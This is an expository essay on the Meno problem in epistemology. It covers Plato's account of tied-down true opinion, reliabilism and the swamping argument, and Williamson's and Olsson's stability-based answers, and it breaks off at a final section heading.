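# The Meno problem: why knowledge might be worth more than reliably true belief

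## What is being compared: true belief, reliable belief and knowledge

The Meno problem is the question of why knowledge should be worth more than a belief that is merely true. It is named after Plato's dialogue the *Meno*, in which Socrates says that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get you there as surely as a guide who knows the road. Meno then wonders why people prize knowledge more.

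According to Olsson's *The Value of Knowledge* (2011), epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) did not treat the question as central until the late 1990s, when several of them noticed that it raised a problem for reliabilism, a leading theory of knowledge. Reliabilism holds that knowledge is, roughly, true belief that comes from a reliable process. How serious the problem is depends on exactly which things are compared, and the words used for them can shift in meaning.

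### Belief, truth, justification, reliability

The knowledge at issue is knowledge that something is the case, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. Knowing a person is different, and philosophers dispute whether knowing how to ride a bicycle is also different. Belief here means outright belief, which is more than thinking something likely. Someone who thought Hillary Clinton was the favourite in 2016, but accepted that she might well lose, did not believe in this sense that she would win. Truth depends on how things are, whether or not anyone can find out, so the claim that a coin landed heads can be true even if nobody checks.

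A mere true belief is a belief that is true but isn't knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is confident, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, but William didn't know that it would. On the traditional view he lacks justification, which is whatever makes a belief appropriate to hold when the aim is truth. Internalists think that justification depends only on what is inside the believer's mind, such as the evidence he could cite if he reflected. Externalists think it can also depend on facts he is unaware of. On most accounts, a justified belief must also be based on good reasons, not just supported by reasons the believer has. If Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but ignores it and believes the neighbourhood is dangerous only because she saw a black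 cat cross the street, her belief isn't justified.

A reliable process is a way of forming beliefs that yields mostly true ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* counts distinct memory, attentive looking and valid deduction as reliable, and guessing, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation as unreliable. Reliability is a property of the process, not of the belief. *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (Goldman and Olsson, 2009) illustrates this with John, a heavy smoker who believes that he will get lung cancer because he read it in his tea leaves. His belief has a good chance of being true, even though reading tea leaves is an unreliable way to form beliefs.

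The example of the stopped clock suggests that knowledge is not the same as justified true belief. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) describes someone who looks at a stopped clock, believes it is going, and happens to look at the moment when it shows the right time. He concludes that this person has a true belief about the time but not knowledge. Russell wanted only to show that some true beliefs are not knowledge, but the example can also show that some justified true beliefs are not. People are entitled to trust clocks, so if this one has always worked before, its owner's belief is justified as well as true, and she still doesn't know what time it is.

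Edmund Gettier made examples of this pattern famous in 1963, and a Gettier case is now any case in which a justified belief is true by luck and so is not knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had already described one around 770, in which travellers see a mirage, walk towards it, and find water under a rock there. Most epistemologists have concluded that knowledge requires a further condition that rules out this sort of luck, but no statement of it is generally accepted.

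The stopped clock also shows why it can be hard to say whether a belief was reliably formed. Looking at clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, but looking at that clock gives the right answer only twice a day. Whether the owner used a reliable process depends on how broadly one describes what she did, and neither description is obviously the correct one. Epistemologists call this the generality problem.

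### Whether knowledge is more than true belief

One could avoid all this by saying that William did know. Crispin Sartwell argued in two papers, in 1991 and 1992, that knowledge is simply true belief. If he is right, neither can be worth more than the other, so there is no value problem.

Aikin (2010), in *'Knowledge Is True Belief' Rebutted*, sets out Sartwell's two arguments. The first uses cases in which a demand for justification seems out of place. In one, a parent keeps believing that a son charged with a grisly murder is innocent, even as the evidence against him mounts. The son is innocent, and Sartwell thinks the parent knew it. The second argument is a dilemma about what justification is for. If justification matters only as a means to true belief, it is a test for whether someone has knowledge, not a part of what knowledge is. If it matters in its own right, inquiry has two goals,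 truth and justification, which can diverge, and Sartwell holds that a notion built out of both is incoherent.

That last step fails. As Aikin points out, being a good sport requires both playing well and playing by the rules. A player can often do better at one by neglecting the other, but nobody thinks this makes the idea of a good sport incoherent. Aikin says less against the other half of the dilemma. He grants that the argument has force against theories that treat justification as a matter of statistics, and he leaves their defence to externalists. This concession matters because the swamping argument also relies on the thought that justification matters only as a means to truth. According to that argument, once a belief is true, a reliable origin adds nothing to its worth.

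Aikin offers a case of his own. Carl loves the number three, bets his house on it at keno, fully confident that it will win, and wins. If Carl says he knew it would come up, the pit boss won't object, because the payout depends only on the result. Carl's wife might object. Aikin thinks people let loose claims to knowledge pass when they care only about truth, and he reads the murder case the same way. Sympathetic friends will say that the parent knew, but a jury would want to hear why the parent believed it. Sartwell has a partial defence against examples like William's, since he doesn't count guesses as beliefs. But this doesn't seem to help with Carl, who was confident enough to bet his house.

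Goldman and Olsson defend a milder view. They think that "know" has two senses, and that in the weaker one it means no more than "believe truly". They argue from the contrast with ignorance. Each person in a room, they say, either knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria or is ignorant of it. Suppose one person believes it because an acquaintance he knew to be untrustworthy told him so. It would be plainly wrong to call him ignorant of it, so he knows it, even though he has only a true belief.

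The argument depends on the claim that anyone who does not know a fact is ignorant of it. In *Goldman on Knowledge as True Belief*, Le Morvan (2005) responds to an earlier version of Goldman's view, but one of his examples also challenges this claim. Billy tells his teacher, correctly, that the capital of Austria is Vienna. Asked for the capitals of France, Japan, Nigeria and New Zealand, he answers Pienna, Sienna, Bienna and Lienna. He believes whatever his friend Sid whispers to him, and Sid has been making up names as a joke. A teacher who found this out might grant that Billy had a true belief about Austria, but she would hardly say that he knew. Yet it also sounds wrong to call him ignorant of the fact that Vienna is the capital, and if he neither knows this fact nor is ignorant of it, the claim is false. Goldman and Olsson could reply that hearing about Sid has led the teacher to use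 "know" in its stronger sense, and appeals to how people talk probably can't settle the matter.

Whether "knowledge" has a weak sense that means only true belief matters little here, because the value problem is about knowledge in a stronger sense. Goldman and Olsson, unlike Sartwell, "cheerfully grant" that the stronger sense exists, and nearly all epistemologists agree. William, Carl and Billy all have true beliefs. If the weak sense were the only one, all three would count as knowers, and we would lose a distinction people draw whenever they care how someone came by a belief.

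### Worth more in what way, and than what?

A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having because of what it brings about, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* illustrates instrumental value with cash under the mattress, which is good only for what it buys, and final value with health. Health is also useful, but people would want it even if it weren't.

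A thing's final value, the value it has for its own sake, can depend on its history as well as on what it is like in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a familiar example. People value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than an exact replica, and they value it for its own sake, though the two differ only in who owned them. If this is possible for dresses, it may be possible for beliefs, so two beliefs that are equally true and equally useful could differ in value because of where they came from.

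Philosophers divide the value problem into three. The primary problem, which Meno raises, is why knowledge is worth more than mere true belief. Suppose Steve believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because he likes their pinstriped uniforms, while Yolanda believes it because she knows their statistics. They would win the same bets, but most people would still rather be in Yolanda's position. The problem is to explain why her position is better, or why it seems better if it isn't.

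The secondary problem compares knowledge with whatever falls just short of it. Carter, Jarvis and Rubin (2013), in *Knowledge*, state it precisely. A component of knowledge is a property that a belief must have to be knowledge but could have without being knowledge. Truth is a component, and so is being both true and justified. The problem is to find a theory on which, for every component, a belief that is knowledge is ordinarily worth more than a belief that has the component but is not knowledge. This is easier than showing that knowledge is always worth more, which some philosophers want.

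An answer to Meno's question may not solve the secondary problem. If Yolanda is better off than Steve because she has good reasons, that doesn't show she is better off than the owner of the stopped clock, who also had good reasons. Mark Kaplan argued in 1985 that she isn't, because whatever is needed to exclude Gettier cases does nothing to advance inquiry and so adds no value. Few have agreed with him. The usual evidence against his view is that people are annoyed to discover that they were right only by luck. This evidence seems rather thin, because the clock's owner also believed, falsely, that it was running, and that mistake might be all she is annoyed about.

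The tertiary problem, which Duncan Pritchard raised, asks whether knowledge is better in kind or only in degree. If knowledge were just a little higher than its nearest neighbours on a single scale of value, it would be odd for philosophers to have given it so much attention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on epistemic value offers an analogy. Murders may typically cost more money than mediocre investments do, but someone who understood only that would have missed what is bad about murder. Simion and Kelp (2016), however, argue in *The tertiary value problem and the superiority of knowledge* that Pritchard's reasons for posing the problem are inadequate. The encyclopedia also reports a rough consensus that it would be enough for knowledge to have more of the same kind of value. So a theory is not obviously defective if it finds no special kind of value in knowledge.

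### An ambiguity in "reliably true belief"

Philosophers who ask whether knowledge is worth more than reliably true belief are not always asking the same thing. Goldman and Olsson define knowledge, on the reliabilist view, with four clauses. A person knows that *p* if and only if

1. *p* is true;
2. the person believes that *p*;
3. a reliable process produced the belief; and
4. the belief meets some suitable condition that excludes Gettier cases.

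For most of their paper they set the last clause aside and work with the other three. On that simple version, reliably true belief is knowledge, so the two can't differ in value. One can still ask a reliabilist whether a true belief is worth more if it came from a reliable process than if it was a lucky guess. The swamping argument is meant to show that it isn't.

Other philosophers think a belief can be true, and come from a source that is nearly always right, without being knowledge. Internalists also require the believer to have access to reasons for the belief, and some virtue epistemologists require her to have reached the truth through her own ability. On these views, we can ask what someone with only reliably true belief is missing. The cases that matter here are those where a belief is dependable but is connected in the wrong way to the fact it is about.

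A country doctor notices that among her feverish patients, the ones with malaria all have mud on their boots. The mosquitoes breed in a marsh, and the road from the marsh villages is unpaved. She starts to diagnose malaria from the boots. The parasite in a patient's blood makes her diagnosis true and also makes it right to prescribe an antimalarial drug. A fact that makes a belief true or a decision right is a justifying factor. The mud is a proxy, a feature that goes along with the justifying factor and that the doctor uses in its place.

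While the road stays as it is, she is right nearly every time, so the simple reliabilist has to say that she knows which patients have malaria, though many people would hesitate to say so. Her colleague, who looks for the parasite under a microscope, is right about as often and would stay that accurate if the council paved the road. But that difference is about how well the two doctors would do later or elsewhere. It is much less clear what the first doctor lacks today, when her patient does have malaria and she has diagnosed it correctly.

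## Plato's question and his answer

Plato's *Meno* begins with Meno, an ambitious aristocrat of about twenty from Thessaly in northern Greece, asking whether virtue can be taught. The Greek word, *aretê*, is broader than "virtue" and covers human goodness or greatness in general. Plato did not write the dialogue to find out what knowledge is worth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*, he probably wrote it around 385 BC, and he set it in 402 BC, a few years before Athens put Socrates to death.

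Socrates would rather settle what virtue is first, but Meno presses him, so he argues from assumptions. He assumes that virtue is always beneficial. Wealth, strength and even courage do good only when good sense directs them, and courage without it is mere boldness, which gets people hurt. He concludes that virtue must be some kind of knowledge, and therefore teachable. Then he looks for people who teach virtue and finds none. His example is Themistocles, a famous Athenian statesman, whose son learned to stand upright on horseback and throw a javelin, though nobody ever called the son good or wise. If virtue were teachable, Themistocles would surely have had his son learn it too. So it seems that virtue isn't knowledge after all, and Meno wonders how there can be any good men.

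Socrates finds a gap in the argument. He and Meno had assumed that only knowledge can guide people to act well. If true opinion can also guide them, there can be good men even though nobody teaches goodness. So he uses the example of the road to Larissa to show that true opinion is as good a guide as knowledge.

### The two guides

In Plato's *Meno* (97a to 98b in the page numbering used in every translation), Socrates compares two guides to Larissa, a city in Meno's part of Greece. One knows the way and can lead others there. The other has never been there and does not know the way, but has a right opinion about which road it is. Socrates says that the second man will be "just as good a guide" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), and Meno agrees. Socrates concludes that right opinion is just as useful as knowledge.

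Meno has second thoughts and says that a man with knowledge will always find the right way, while a man with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates asks whether someone who always has right opinion won't always be right, so long as his opinion is right. Meno concedes at once, perhaps too quickly. He seems to have in mind a man who relies on opinion in general, on this road and others, and he is correct that such a man will sometimes get lost. Socrates is also correct, because he is asking only about a man whose opinion is right. His comparison makes the value of knowledge much harder to explain, because it rules out the obvious answer that people who know make fewer mistakes.

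Meno now wonders why people prize knowledge more than right opinion, and why the two are different at all. If they are equally good guides, it isn't obvious how they differ, and Socrates has to find a difference before he can say what that difference is worth.

### The statues of Daedalus

His answer starts with a joke about the statues of Daedalus, the legendary first sculptor, which were said to move. Socrates says that an untied statue isn't worth much, because it will run off like a runaway slave, but a tied one is worth a great deal, because the statues are beautiful. True opinions are similar. They do nothing but good while they stay, but they soon run away from the soul unless someone ties them down with *aitias logismos*. Lamb translates this as "causal reasoning", and it means roughly reasoning out the explanation. Once tied, opinions become knowledge and stay where they are. Socrates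 says this is why people prize knowledge more than right opinion.

Socrates then admits that he is only guessing. But he adds at 98b that he is not guessing when he says that right opinion and knowledge are different, and that this is one of the few things he would claim to know. This is striking, since he usually insists on how little he knows, but he doesn't claim to know what the difference consists in, or that knowledge is worth more. Even this modest claim is a little awkward. If knowing something requires being able to explain why it is so, Socrates should be able to explain why the two differ, and the only explanation he has offered is the one he calls a guess. He may have another in mind, or he may be using "know" more loosely here.

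Right after comparing opinions to statues, Socrates gets Meno to agree again that right opinion is no worse than knowledge as a guide to action. So he keeps his earlier point about Larissa. Someone who only has to get there today can do it with an untied opinion.

### The slave and the square

Socrates also says that tying down an opinion is recollection, an idea from earlier in the conversation. Meno had objected that nobody can search for what he doesn't know, because he wouldn't recognise it if he found it. Socrates replied with a story he had heard from priests and priestesses, that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is remembering. To demonstrate this, he called over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who had never studied geometry (82b to 86b).

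Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says twice as long, but sides of four feet give an area of sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make a larger one, and draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original square contains two, so the tilted square has twice the area, eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. The length is 2√2 feet, which is not a whole number or a fraction, and the boy answers by pointing to the line.

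At 85c–d, Socrates and Meno agree that the boy still doesn't know this. He has true opinions, which the questions have stirred up as if in a dream. If someone asked him the same things "many times and in many ways", he would end up knowing them as precisely as anyone.

It is rather surprising that the slave boy doesn't know already, since he has just followed a proof and Socrates insists that the answers were the boy's own. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Plato's Epistemology*, points out that Socrates lets him go wrong twice so that he will think for himself rather than wait to be led. Wolfsdorf argues that the boy still lacks knowledge because he does not adequately grasp why his conclusion is true, which seems right. A person can agree to each step of a proof without being able to put the steps together, and the boy might be lost if he had to double a square of a different size. Going over the proof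 many times would help him remember it, and going over it in different ways would help him with other squares. Socrates asks for both and doesn't say which matters more.

Plato doesn't use the word "recollection" quite consistently. Socrates tells Meno to watch the boy recollecting while the boy is still giving wrong answers, but at 98a recollection is what ties down a true opinion that someone already has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the word seems to mean only the later part of the process there. Neither this inconsistency nor the claim about past lives matters much to the value of knowledge. Socrates refuses to vouch for the details, and Wolfsdorf thinks the theory creates more serious problems than those it was meant to solve. One can drop the theory and still hold that a person has to work out the explanation for himself.

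### What the tie is

Many readers have found in 98a an early version of the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Socrates starts with true opinion and adds *logismos*, reasoning, which sounds like having good grounds. The boy's reasoning does give him good grounds for his answer.

The word *aitia* counts against this reading. Wolfsdorf explains that an *aitia* is whatever is responsible for a thing's being as it is, so asking for one means asking why the thing is that way. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates says that in his youth he thought it extraordinary to know the *aitia* of each thing, that is, why it comes to be, perishes and exists. Good grounds for a belief need not explain anything. If the oracle at Delphi always tells the truth, its announcement that Socrates was the wisest of the Greeks gave him good reason to believe that he was, but it baffled him because he didn't think he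 was wise at all.

The second guide to Larissa may be in a similar position. Plato does not say where the guide's opinion came from. If a trustworthy friend told him the way, he has as much justification as most people have for most of what they believe, yet Socrates would presumably still say he has only right opinion.

Most scholars writing in English now stress explanation or understanding, according to Nawar (2013) in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*. On Fine's reading of 98a in *The Possibility of Inquiry* (2014), a person knows that *p* if and only if he believes that *p*, *p* is true, and he can explain why *p* is true. Some scholars go further and would translate *epistēmē*, usually translated as "knowledge", as "understanding". Schwab (2015), in *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno*, argues that Socrates is more charitably read as giving an account of understanding,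 and that justification has no place in interpreting the dialogue. On this view, working out the explanation of a fact means seeing how it is grounded in the natures of the fundamental things in its field. For the boy, this would presumably mean tracing his answer back to what squares and diagonals are.

Wolfsdorf thinks the tie can be both an explanation and a justification, because the reasons that show the boy in the geometry lesson why his answer is true are also his grounds for believing it. Wolfsdorf calls the result "explanatory knowledge". This describes the boy well, but it doesn't settle whether his reasons turn opinion into knowledge because they explain or because they justify. The word *aitia* suggests they do so because they explain.

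This reading is harder to apply to the road to Larissa. Someone who knows the way does not obviously know *why* it is the way. He seems to differ from the other guide only in having been there, and walking along a road doesn't explain anything about it. Fine mentions that Socrates may mean the road only as an analogy, which need not fit his definition exactly. Nawar notes that scholars often compare it with a passage in the *Theaetetus*, a dialogue about what knowledge is. There, Socrates says that a jury can reach the right verdict about a robbery without knowing what happened, because the jurors didn't see it and clever speakers persuaded them in a short time. Nawar proposes that knowledge, for Plato, has to result from the knower's own abilities, whereas the jurors' opinion results from the speakers' skill. This fits the boy, who answers for himself, and it would also fit a guide who has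 seen the road for himself, but it doesn't explain why Socrates asks for an *aitia*.

Socrates also doesn't say in the *Meno* whether a person must know the explanation or need only believe it. As Wolfsdorf observes, the *Theaetetus* takes up this problem for one kind of account that might turn true belief into knowledge. It is hard to see how merely believing the account could give a person knowledge, but requiring him to know it makes the definition of knowledge circular.

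Other words in the passage suggest that permanence is what matters. Loose statues run away and tied ones stay, and Socrates calls tied opinions "abiding" just before he says why people prize knowledge. But permanence is a result of the tie, not what the tie consists of, so it is better understood as an answer to Meno's question about value. Socrates' words probably fit best with the reading that knowledge is true opinion together with its explanation, and that people prize it because it lasts.

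### Statesmen who govern by right opinion

At 99b, Socrates returns to virtue and applies the distinction to Themistocles and other statesmen. They governed by right opinion, not knowledge, he says, which is why they could not make others like themselves. He compares them to soothsayers, who say many true things without knowing what they are saying. Their virtue seems to be a gift from the gods. At 100a he allows for an exception, a statesman who could make another man a statesman. Such a man would be like the seer Tiresias in Homer's underworld, who alone among the dead has understanding while the rest are flitting shadows.

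It is hard to know how seriously to take this. Socrates infers that the statesmen lacked knowledge from their failure to teach virtue, which assumes that people who know something can teach it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his larger argument assumes that knowledge, and only knowledge, is taught, which conflicts with the geometry lesson, where the boy supposedly learns without a teacher. The dialogue also reaches two incompatible conclusions, that virtue is teachable knowledge and that it is true opinion from the gods. *On the Teaching of Virtue in Plato's Meno* (Stone 2010) argues that Plato endorses neither.

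Socrates denies that statesmen such as Themistocles had knowledge, even though Themistocles was right for long enough to govern a city. His opinions either stayed with him or gave way to new ones that were also right. This suggests that a true opinion does not become knowledge just by lasting.

### Two claims in one answer

Socrates tells Meno both that tied beliefs last and that they rest on the explanation of why they are true. He treats the explanation as the reason they last, and often it is. If the boy understands why the diagonal gives the double square, a confident stranger will struggle to persuade him that the answer is three feet, and if he forgets the answer he can work it out again.

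But a belief can last without an explanation, and someone can understand an explanation and soon forget it. A stubborn man may believe all his life that the left-hand road goes to Larissa without knowing why he thinks so, while a student may understand a proof in the afternoon and lose it by the evening. The stubborn man has what matters if knowledge is worth more because it lasts, but the student was better off that afternoon if knowledge is worth more because of the explanation. The benefit of lasting also comes later, so it cannot be what the country doctor who goes by muddy boots lacks today, whereas she could have or lack an explanation when she makes the diagnosis. Some modern philosophers have defended the claim that knowledge lasts longer than true belief, and others have developed the claim about explanation into accounts of what it is to understand why something is so.

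## Does knowledge last longer than true belief?

Socrates told Meno that people prize knowledge because it stays put. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has revived this answer and stated it as a comparison of probabilities. According to Williamson (2000), in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, someone whose cognitive faculties are in good order is more likely to believe a thing tomorrow if she knows it today than if she merely believes it truly today. In symbols,

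A person is more likely to believe *p* tomorrow if she knows *p* today than if she believes *p* truly today but does not know it.

According to the stability thesis, doubts and misleading evidence are less likely to dislodge knowledge than mere true belief. The thesis compares knowledge with beliefs that are also true, so it doesn't depend on people who know being right more often. Williamson accepts that doubts and misleading evidence sometimes do dislodge knowledge.

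The advantage of knowledge takes time to appear. Williamson writes, "We do not value knowledge more than true belief for instant gratification." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller to Larissa whose road seems at first to be going the wrong way. If she knows it is the right road, she will probably keep going, but if she has only a true belief, she may lose confidence and turn back.

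### The burglar

Williamson's main example is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, although he is more likely to get caught the longer he stays. A reasonable explanation is that when he went in, he knew there was a diamond in the house.

A burglar can believe truly that there is a diamond in the house without knowing it. Suppose someone told him that there is a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond is in a drawer. He is right that the house contains a diamond, but his only reason for thinking so is false, and he will discover this as soon as he looks under the bed. He will then probably give up and leave. A burglar who knows about the diamond can't be in this position, because a belief that depends essentially on a falsehood isn't knowledge. Since "he believed truly" also applies to the burglar who is likely to leave early, "he knew" makes the long search more probable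 and explains it better.

One might try to explain the burglar's persistence without appealing to knowledge, by saying that he had a true belief that didn't rest on a falsehood. Williamson replies that the house might contain misleading evidence, such as a forged receipt for the sale of the diamond. A burglar who was going to find the receipt would probably leave early, and Williamson thinks that such a burglar didn't know about the diamond even before he found the receipt. This is less convincing than the case of the bed, because it seems at least as natural to say that he knew when he walked in and stopped knowing when he read the receipt. Adding that the burglar was stubborn doesn't help either. Stubbornness would keep him searching, but plenty of people who know things aren't stubborn about them.

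Confidence doesn't explain the difference either. Williamson imagines a visitor who knocks at your door while you keep quiet inside. If he knows you are in, he will probably take offence. If he only truly believes it, he may well decide he was wrong and leave without a grudge. He may do so even if he was extremely confident when he knocked, since he may have been even more confident that you would answer if you were in.

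Williamson also gives a numerical model with three equally likely cases: a person knows something and acts, believes it truly without knowing it and doesn't act, or doesn't believe it and doesn't act. The correlation with acting is then 1 for knowing and only ½ for believing truly. He chose the numbers to show that knowledge can predict action better than true belief does, and he grants that true belief is often the better predictor.

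A difference in stability can matter a great deal over a long journey. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a belief with good grounds survives each doubt with probability 0.95, a belief without them survives with probability 0.6, and the doubts are independent. The grounded belief is then about 1.6 times as likely to survive one doubt, and about four times as likely to survive three (0.95³ ≈ 0.86, compared with 0.6³ ≈ 0.22).

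### The dogmatist and the predator alarm

The obvious objection is that a dogmatist's belief is the most stable of all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who knows a thing is presumably responding to good reasons, so she would tend to change her mind if she met good evidence against it, whereas a dogmatist wouldn't. If the dogmatist happens to be right, his true belief will outlast most knowledge, even though it isn't knowledge itself.

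Williamson concedes this, so he restricts the thesis to people whose faculties are in good order, which excludes dogmatists. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), was not satisfied, partly because some faculties exist to keep us alive rather than to give us true beliefs. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a creature that hears a sudden noise and is instantly convinced that a predator is nearby. The creature is usually wrong, but the mechanism is worth having as long as it goes off when there really is a predator. On those occasions the creature has a firm true belief based on little evidence, and its faculties are working properly.

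This objection is weaker than the one about the dogmatist, because a firm belief need not last. The creature only has to be convinced for long enough to run up a tree, and it may calm down immediately if it looks down and sees a rabbit. But the example shows that "in good order" is ambiguous. If it means that the faculties do what they are for, a creature with such faculties could still hold on to beliefs regardless of the evidence. If it means that the faculties respond properly to evidence, the restriction excludes both the dogmatist and the alarm, but the thesis becomes much less surprising. It then comes close to the claim that people who hold beliefs for good reasons, and drop them when the reasons fail, will keep their well-supported beliefs.

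Olsson (2007), in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*, gives a different reply to Kvanvig: a few dogmatists don't refute a claim about what usually happens, just as aeroplanes don't refute the claim that birds are more likely to fly than non-birds. This is right, but it depends on how many dogmatists there are. In the illustration above, if some of the people without good grounds are dogmatists whose beliefs survive every doubt, while the others' beliefs survive each doubt with probability 0.6, dogmatists would have to make up about 82 per cent of the group before the group as a whole kept its beliefs more often over three doubts than people with good grounds. Over thirty doubts, 22 per cent would be enough. This calculation probably makes grounded beliefs look more fragile than they are, because real doubts aren't independent, and someone who has answered a doubt once can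 usually answer it again. Still, if all that matters is which beliefs are left after a very long time, few ways of holding a belief do better than dogmatism.

### When the facts change

The dogmatist's fault is easier to see when the facts change. Suppose two drivers, a dogmatist and one who knows the road, both correctly believe that the left-hand road will take them to Larissa. Overnight a flood carries away a bridge on that road. When they come to a sign saying that the road is closed, the driver who knew the road turns round. The dogmatist drives on to the riverbank, because no evidence could shake his belief when it was true and none can now that it is false.

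Reasonable people's beliefs can also outlast the facts. In the chapter *A State of Mind* from the same book, Williamson (2000) describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard of Lincoln's assassination. He still reasonably believes that Lincoln is President, but he no longer knows it, because it is no longer true. He will keep this belief until the news reaches him, whereas a dogmatist would keep it even after reading the newspaper.

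So persistence doesn't seem valuable in itself. More plausibly, we want a belief to persist for as long as it is true. Olsson resists this conclusion in a footnote to *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson 2009). He points out that we can always include the date in what someone believes. "Ronald Reagan is the president" was true and became false, but "Ronald Reagan is the president on 1 June 1985" will always be true. If we state every belief this way, a true belief never becomes false, and it is always good to keep it.

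This is a coherent way to count beliefs, but it doesn't help the driver. She can keep her true belief that the bridge was open on Monday for the rest of her life, but on Tuesday she will still need to know whether it is open that day. On Olsson's description, the dogmatist is right to keep his belief about Monday, and his mistake is to form a new belief about Tuesday without looking at the sign. The mistake is the same and just as harmful. Calling it a fault in acquiring beliefs rather than in keeping them only means that stability can't explain what is wrong with it.

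Being willing to change one's mind can also lead to giving up a true belief. If the sign is a prank and the bridge is still standing, the dogmatist will get to Larissa and the other driver may turn back. Nobody can be sure of giving up a belief exactly when it becomes false. Good grounds help, because someone who knows the road well may notice that the sign is in an odd place, or that the river is low. The best case for the stability thesis seems to be that knowledge often helps people tell a good reason for changing their minds from a bad one, even though it doesn't make them immovable.

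But if the bridge stands all week, the dogmatist's belief does persist for as long as it is true, and he arrives safely. He would have kept the belief even if it had become false, which shows that he manages his beliefs badly, but not that he was any worse at finding his way when the facts stayed the same.

### Why unreliable sources get found out

Williamson doesn't think anyone can define knowledge as belief plus other conditions. Reliabilists do define it that way, and for them it is less obvious why knowledge should be stable. On their view, a person can know something without having in mind any reasons she could use to answer a doubt. Olsson argues that her belief will still tend to last longer, because people usually discover when a source is unreliable.

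His example is a driver who relies on a navigation computer to get to Larissa. The computer is unreliable, but at the first junction it correctly tells her to turn right. If she goes on using it, it is likely to make a mistake sooner or later, perhaps by sending her down a road that ends in the middle of nowhere. She then concludes that she can't trust the computer and begins to doubt that she should have turned right at the first junction, so she loses a true belief. This would have been less likely with a reliable computer.

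Olsson divides his argument into two claims:

1. A true belief is more likely to last if a reliable process produced it than if an unreliable one did.
2. A person is more likely to complete a long action successfully if the true belief it depends on lasts.

Olsson concludes that reliably formed true beliefs make success in long actions more likely. As he notes, this doesn't follow automatically. Academic philosophers are more likely than others to have doctorates, and people with doctorates are more likely to be well paid, but academic philosophers are not especially well paid. The inference is safe if the source of the belief makes no further difference to success once we know whether the belief lasted. Olsson finds this plausible. It probably isn't quite true of the driver, since a reliable computer will also direct her better at the later junctions, but this strengthens his conclusion.

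The first claim needs more defence, because it depends on what people are like. They must be reliable enough in other ways to notice the computer's mistakes, and willing to give up beliefs when they do. They must also meet similar problems again and tend to use the same methods on them. The most doubtful requirement is that they remember where their beliefs came from. A driver who has forgotten that the computer told her about the first junction has no reason to reconsider that belief when the computer makes a mistake. Olsson reports that in psychological experiments people rarely remembered their reasons for a belief, and often kept the belief after learning that the original evidence for it was worthless. The philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded in 1986 that people do not generally keep track of their reasons.

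Olsson answers that the people in these experiments had no particular interest in the beliefs or in defending them. He thinks that people do keep track of where their beliefs came from when it matters, especially when they may have to account for them, as scientists and politicians do. This is sensible, but it limits the thesis quite severely. Dogmatists may be rare, but nearly everyone has beliefs whose origin they have forgotten, and an unreliable source may not make those beliefs any less stable. The benefit of reliably formed belief also depends on a record of where the belief came from, which reliabilists don't count as part of knowledge. Olsson accepts this, and adds that the record could be on paper or in a computer file.

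Kvanvig also objected that any link between knowledge and stability would be "highly contingent". Olsson agrees that the link is contingent but asks why that should matter. It matters if knowledge has to be worth more in every possible situation. But to explain why people actually value knowledge, an advantage that holds in most of the situations they meet may be enough.

### Beliefs that need upkeep

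Carter and colleagues think they can do without most of Olsson's assumptions about what people are like. They start from the fact that a belief is an ongoing state, not a one-off event. Once a cup of coffee is ready, it no longer matters whether the machine that made it was a good one. Good maintenance of a home is also valuable only as a means, but it stays valuable when the home is already pleasant, because the home won't stay pleasant without it.

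On one account, beliefs are like homes. Someone can form a belief well and then manage it well, by being ready to respond if evidence against it turns up. Good management remains useful after the belief is true, so a true belief that is knowledge is ordinarily worth more than one that isn't. This account also handles the dogmatist well. He would maintain his beliefs just as carefully if they were false, so his way of managing them doesn't favour truth over falsehood.

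The account also answers the secondary problem of why knowledge is worth more than a justified true belief that falls short of it. Bertie puts a ridiculous new hat in his closet and later believes, correctly, that it is there. In the ordinary version of the story, he knows this. In the other, his valet Jeeves has spent the day clearing the closet of clothes unfit for a gentleman and has uncharacteristically missed the hat. Bertie's belief is still true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, and it is easier to lose. If Jeeves mentions what he has been doing, Bertie will reasonably conclude that the hat is gone. Bertie can manage his beliefs well in both versions, but his surroundings are less favourable in the second. Carter and colleagues conclude that favourable surroundings add a value of their own.

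This seems right, and it explains why someone might care about avoiding Gettier cases. But maintaining a home is worth something only if the home will still be there later. If the council will demolish Bertie's flat tomorrow morning, it doesn't matter tonight whether anyone has looked after the roof. Similarly, if Jeeves is out and Bertie is already walking to the closet to fetch his hat, it makes no difference to Bertie which story he is in. This is presumably why Carter and colleagues say only that knowledge is "ordinarily" worth more.

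### When a mere true belief is just as stable

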